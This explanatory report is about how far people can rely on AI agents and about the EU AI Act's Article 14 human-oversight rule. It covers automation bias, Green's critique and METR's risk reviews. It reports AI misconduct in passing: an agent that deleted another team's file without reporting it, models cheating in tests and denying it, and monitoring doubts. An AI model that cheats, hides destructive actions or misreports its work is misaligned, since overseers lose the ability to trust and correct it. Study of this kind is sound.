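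Faisal describes a run in which an agent that was supposed to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion. A user who checked only the amount of free space would have counted the run as a success.

Cheating rates can differ widely between models from the same company. Gray Swan found cheating in 8.0% of runs with Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% with Gemini 4 Hydrogen, in reports published six days apart in November 2026. Someone who moved from Neon to Hydrogen and kept the same level of trust would face more than twice as much cheating on these tasks. A user who gave up on Google's agents after trying Gemini 3.8 Flash might undertrust Neon. These rates come from test scenarios and could be quite different in everyday use.

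Sometimes a new version behaves much like the last. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports results from the AI Security Institute, a British government research body. In its cybersecurity tests, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of 475 runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, differences small enough to be due to chance. Users could have trusted each version about as much as the last, at least on this measure, but they could not have known that until someone tested it. Asking the agent isn't enough, since most of the models the institute tested would not admit to cheating.

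A new model can also make checking less effective. Suppose the developer's agent succeeds 90% of the time and her checks catch 80% of its errors, which gives her about 79 per task. An update raises its success rate to 94%, but the remaining errors are more convincing and she catches only 20% of them. Her best choice is now to stop checking, which gives her 76, slightly less than before even though the agent succeeds more often. If she goes on checking because it used to work, she gets only 70.

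### Choosing what to check

Anthropic advises against rules that require a person to approve every action, because they slow people down without necessarily making anything safer. It argues that people should instead be able to monitor an agent and intervene when it matters. Testers refused less often as a session went on, which supports asking for fewer approvals, provided the remaining requests are the important ones.

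Only about 0.8% of the actions that Anthropic examined across its customers' agents appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, eight of them irreversible, and the only two dangerous actions are among those eight. If a person has to approve only the irreversible actions instead of all 1,000, the share of requests that are dangerous rises from one in 500 to one in four, so each request deserves much more attention.

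Asking for approval less often won't be enough, because the testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session. Something also has to identify the risky actions correctly. The 0.8% figure is based on Claude's own judgment of single actions, and steps that look harmless separately can do harm together.

Companies can also reduce the damage from mistakes by making more actions reversible. If a backup cuts the loss from a faulty change from 300 to 20, the developer gains 82 per task on average by delegating without checking at the true success rate of 85%, about the same as she gains by checking. Her belief in a 98% success rate then does no harm. But a backup helps only if someone notices the mistake in time, and the other team might not discover for weeks that its file has gone.

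Random checks are better for correcting beliefs. If the developer checks one task in ten, she will have checked 20 after 200 tasks. Her chance of finding at least two errors is 71% if the agent's true success rate is 85%, but only 4% if it is 98%. If she is right about the agent, the checks cost her about 85 in total, less than the value of one successful change. But nine in ten harmful actions would still go unchecked, so she should review irreversible actions separately.

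Since August 2026, Anthropic has been replacing most approval requests with its automated check, though it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The check probably catches more dangerous commands than tired users do, but it missed 11% of them in Anthropic's study. Users will also see fewer of the agent's decisions, and they now need to judge correctly how reliable the check is, as well as the agent.

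After an update, the developer could check every task for a while, planting errors in some to test her own checking. She would go back to checking one in ten only if the agent does well and she reliably catches the planted errors.

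## The European Union's rule on human oversight

A developer can usually decide how closely to check a coding agent. But European Union law will require that a person be able to oversee AI systems that help decide who gets a job interview or asylum. Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, lists what that person must be able to do. It includes a warning against relying on AI too much, but nothing about relying on it too little. Because of a delay adopted in July 2026, the article won't apply to anyone until December 2027.

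### What Article 14 requires

The rule covers AI systems the Act classes as high-risk. Some are high-risk because of what people use them for. *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*, a summary by SCL, a society of technology lawyers, lists biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, migration, asylum and border control. Others are high-risk because they are part of a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a lift or a toy. Software that helps doctors make diagnoses can also qualify. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites an official estimate that 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk. An agent that edits spreadsheets or writes code would normally fall outside the rule.

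Under the current text, published as the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider (the company that develops the system) must enable the people who oversee it to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse its output, or decide not to use it;
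- interrupt it so that it stops safely.

The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can exempt police, border and asylum authorities. If each checker wrongly confirms 20% of false matches and wrongly rejects 10% of true ones, and their mistakes are independent, together they will confirm only 4% of false matches but reject 19% of true ones. If both defer to the machine for the same reason, the second check adds much less protection.

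The deployer, the Act's term for the organisation that uses the system, chooses the overseers. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, they must have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months.

Laux and Ruschemeier point out that only the provider has an explicit duty to make overseers aware of over-reliance, even though tiredness and workload, which the provider doesn't control, contribute to it. They think the deployer's duty to assign competent, trained people plausibly includes ensuring this awareness.

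### Automation bias

Article 14 uses the term "automation bias" for the tendency to rely automatically or too heavily on an AI's output. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes two forms of this bias. People may fail to act because the system gave no alert, or follow its advice despite evidence that it is wrong.

According to Laux and Ruschemeier, psychologists see automation bias mainly as a problem of attention. It can therefore occur without overtrust. A caseworker may know that an AI gets one application in ten wrong, yet accept its assessment of her eightieth file of the day without reading a letter in it that contradicts the AI. Telling her the error rate again won't help, though a lighter workload might.

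Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first EU rule to name a cognitive bias. They worry that providers will treat it as a duty to print a warning in the manual. They think a warning alone would not be enough, because Article 14 also requires that people can oversee the system "effectively".

### When the rule applies

Article 14 was due to apply to the sensitive uses from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved that date to 2 December 2027, and set 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Lawmakers delayed the rule because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

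Many systems will have longer to comply, because a system already on the market when the rules start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. A private employer could therefore keep using an old recruitment tool for years without the required oversight features. Its staff might need those features less, though, since an unchanged system gives them time to learn where it fails.

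### What the rule assumes about the overseer

Article 14 requires an overseer to correctly understand what the system can do and to recognize her own tendency to defer to it. The provider must supply much of the information she needs. Under the European Commission's *Article 13*, the instructions must state the system's accuracy, any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy and, when appropriate, how well the system performs for particular groups of people.

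This is more useful than a single average, but it is not a full competence profile, because the provider can list only the weaknesses it knows about or can foresee. The overseer still has to recognise those weaknesses in the case in front of her and know when her own judgment is better than the system's. The article lets her override any output but doesn't require evidence that her overrides improve decisions.

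Article 14 doesn't mention undertrust. Parts of it could cover the problem, since an overseer who properly understands a system's capacities shouldn't underestimate them, and rejecting a correct output can also harm someone's health or rights. But providers that want to show they have dealt with automation bias have a reason to make overseers more doubtful, for example by having the system display warnings that its output may be wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that this could lead people to override the system too often. They suggest that lawmakers may have accepted some human error in order to keep people in charge.

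That price rises as AI improves. Suppose an overseer reviews 1,000 yes-or-no decisions, and she overrides 60% of the AI's wrong answers and 10% of its right ones:

| AI's accuracy alone | Wrong answers she corrects | Right answers she reverses | Accuracy with her oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 120 | 80 | 84% |
| 90% | 60 | 90 | 87% |
| 98% | 12 | 98 | 89.4% |

She catches most of the errors in every case, but she improves only the least accurate system. If she knew that the AI was right 98% of the time, she would presumably override it less often, but an overseer who based her opinion of it on an older version might not.

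### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on human oversight of government algorithms, and argued that most evidence shows people can't do what these policies expect of them. Police in London had the power to disagree with a facial recognition system, but they relied on it too much and thought its matches were correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several parts of the United States relied too little on algorithms' recommendations. They often overrode recommendations to release defendants, which led to more people in detention.

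Green also thinks the job is inherently difficult, because governments usually adopt an algorithm that predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check its predictions. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a less accurate person can still help if she knows something the algorithm doesn't, as the radiologists who worked with AI did. Green also mentions an evaluation of a child-welfare tool in which staff overrode many of its errors. The evidence gives good reason not to assume that oversight works, though it doesn't show that oversight always fails.

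Green's second objection is that a promise of oversight can make a bad system seem acceptable. Suppose an agency considers an AI that gets 70% of cases right. If the agency expects staff to catch 90% of the errors, it will expect 97% accuracy and may approve the system. If staff catch only 15%, accuracy will be 74.5%, even if they never reverse a right answer. Here the agency goes wrong by overestimating its staff, which it can do even if it knows exactly how accurate the AI is.

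One of Green's examples is a 2016 ruling by the Wisconsin Supreme Court on COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court allowed judges to consider its scores in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld one man's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same sentence without the score. Green argues that if a score can't change any sentence, there is no reason to use it.

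Oversight can also shift blame. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, their chief blamed a sloppy investigation. The chief had also admitted the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues the leaders who chose the system bore more responsibility than the officers who used it.

### Reasons to keep a person in charge

A person who signs a decision can explain it, hear objections and answer for the result, even if she doesn't make the decision more accurate. This is a strong reason to involve someone, provided the people who chose the system remain accountable too. The AI Act partly secures this shared accountability by giving duties to both providers and deployers. A provider that fails in its duty to make overseers aware of automation bias could face a substantial fine, but Laux and Ruschemeier expect such failures to be hard to prove.

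Oversight can also be worthwhile even when it lowers accuracy, if the errors it prevents are much worse than the ones it causes. In the last row of the table, the overseer corrects 12 wrong answers and reverses 98 right ones. She does more good than harm if letting a wrong answer through is more than about eight times as bad as reversing a right one. That could easily be true if the wrong answers would send people back to a country where they face torture.

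But this argument depends on her catching the rare errors. Testers of coding agents refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. If she caught the same share of errors and still reversed 10% of right answers, a missed error would have to be about 36 times as bad as a wrongly reversed answer for her review to be worthwhile. The case for a stop button is stronger, because an overseer who is poor at judging single applications may still notice that the system has refused everyone from one town since Tuesday.

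### Whether warnings and training help

Training can reduce automation bias, but in studies that Green cites, the bias persisted even after people were trained and explicitly told to verify the system's output. Explaining an algorithm's recommendations sometimes made people trust the recommendations more, even when those recommendations were wrong. Green considers it more promising to have people make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion. Most of this research predates current language models, so it provides little evidence about how well people could learn to oversee today's agents.

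A general warning can reduce over-reliance and still make decisions worse. Suppose the overseer of the 90% accurate AI takes a course on automation bias. Afterwards she overrides 80% of its wrong answers instead of 60%, but also 20% of its right ones instead of 10%. She accepts half as many wrong answers as before, so the course would look successful in a study that counted only those. But her overall accuracy falls from 87% to 80%.

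Warnings can be more useful if they prompt people to compare the advice with what they know. Health workers in India said that a chatbot's official tone prompted them to do this, and they rejected most of its wrong advice. But an overseer who faces an unfamiliar kind of case may have no relevant training to check the advice against.

The AI Act also has a wider rule on "AI literacy", the skills and knowledge people need to use AI in an informed way. It originally required organisations to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Since July 2026, organisations only have to take measures to support its development. The European Parliament and Council justified this change partly by the burden on smaller firms. Bundesnetzagentur's *AI literacy*, the German regulator's guidance, explains that no employee has to reach a particular level and that the law prescribes no standard training.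 The regulator recommends evaluating the training regularly, but a company could probably comply by offering a suitable course without finding out whether its staff then rely on AI more sensibly.

### Testing the person and the AI together

Green would require government agencies to show that human oversight works before they adopt an algorithm for important decisions. Researchers would first run laboratory tests of how ordinary people use the algorithm, which are quick and cheap, and then test the professionals who would use it in practice. The agency would publish the results with its reasons for wanting the algorithm, and could adopt it only after the public or an elected body had approved. After that, the agency would have to keep monitoring how staff used the algorithm.

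The radiology experiment shows why testing the AI alone isn't enough. The AI did better than most of the radiologists, but using it didn't help them.

The result also depends on what the specialists are compared with. The US loan specialists who had the most helpful version of an AI's advice would pass if they only had to do better than specialists without the advice, even though they made eight more errors per hundred applications than the AI would have made alone. Green accepts that a trustworthy algorithm should make most decisions by itself when they need little discretion. For other decisions, a regulator could reasonably insist on a person even if that meant eight more errors per hundred, but it should know about the extra errors when it does so.

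Such tests can be expensive because they need many decisions. A study would need about 300 decisions made with the AI and 300 without it to reliably detect a rise in correct decisions from 68% to 78%. Detecting a rise to 72% would take about 2,000 of each, and more if the same few people made many of the decisions. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that testing every oversight arrangement could be ideal, but they doubt that European lawmakers would require it for all high-risk systems.

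### Leaving the judgment to specialists

A regulator could instead have specialists assess what an AI can do and how dangerous it is, so that ordinary overseers don't have to. METR did this kind of work in 2026, but it examined the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models, not decisions about jobs or benefits.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of its models causing catastrophic harm by pursuing unintended goals was low. Their best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

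A reassuring result means little if the method would probably have given the same result in a dangerous situation. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the risk is high. If a method reports low risk 95% of the time when the risk is low and 70% of the time when it is high, a reassuring report reduces that chance only to about 16%. If the method reported low risk only 10% of the time when the risk was high, the chance would fall to less than 3%. Someone who read only METR's agreement that the risk was low could therefore become much too confident. The main reason for the agreement will also disappear as models become more capable.

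Specialists can see evidence that the public can't. Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed Anthropic's internal report, which included examples missing from the public version. Those examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. But the internal report was their only source, and they called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, though it did neither.

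METR had much more access for its next assessment, which covered the risks of AI speeding up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A companion report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), lacks most of the evidence that METR found most informative, which Anthropic removed because it could help competitors. Readers could see METR's main conclusions but could not check much of the reasoning.

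Specialists also can't tell how a particular office will use a system. They might find that a recruitment tool is unreliable for applicants with foreign degrees, but someone still has to check whether recruiters notice when an applicant has a foreign degree and treat the tool's advice differently.

### What a regulator would have to measure

Suppose an AI assesses 1,000 benefit applications. It gets 98% of the 800 routine ones right, but only 70% of the 200 that include foreign documents. A caseworker alone gets 85% of both kinds right. The table shows how her belief about the AI affects the results if she always uses whichever she thinks is more accurate:

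| What she believes about the AI | What she does | Correct decisions | Welfare loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% on routine cases, 70% on foreign documents | Accepts its routine decisions and makes the others herself | 954 | 0 |
| 92% on everything | Accepts everything | 924 | 30 |
| 80% on everything | Decides everything herself | 850 | 104 |

A regulator who asked only for her overall estimate would find the second belief accurate, because the AI's average is about 92%. The regulator would have to ask about each kind of case separately to find the mistake. In this example, the undertrust in the last row, which Article 14 doesn't name, does more than three times as much damage as treating every case alike.

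The regulator would also need to know how accurate the caseworker is without the AI, since that determines when she should rely on it. It would have to count both the wrong outputs she accepts and the right ones she rejects. How often she overrides the AI is a poor substitute for these counts. Green notes that some official guidance treats very frequent agreement with the AI as a sign that no human is really deciding. But if an AI is right in 980 of 1,000 cases, an overseer who has to override it in 100 cases must reverse at least 80 right answers.

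All this requires knowing the right answers, which can be difficult. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a recruitment tool whose provider considers it fair if women's chance of an interview is at least 80% of men's. If three of ten women and four of ten men get interviews, the tool falls short at 75%, but an overseer may still reasonably judge the selection fair. Some decisions can only be checked much later. COMPAS predicts arrests over two years, so a deployer that kept the logs of a similar system for only six months could have deleted them before anyone knew whether its predictions were right.

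The regulator could avoid some of these problems by mixing in test cases with answers that experts have agreed on. It would need many test cases, because one bad decision isn't enough to tell whether an overseer is biased. It would also have to repeat the test after major updates to the AI. Overseers should also estimate the AI's accuracy on each kind of case. If an overseer's estimates are wrong, she needs better information about the AI. If they are right and she still accepts errors she could have caught, her employer should look at her workload first.
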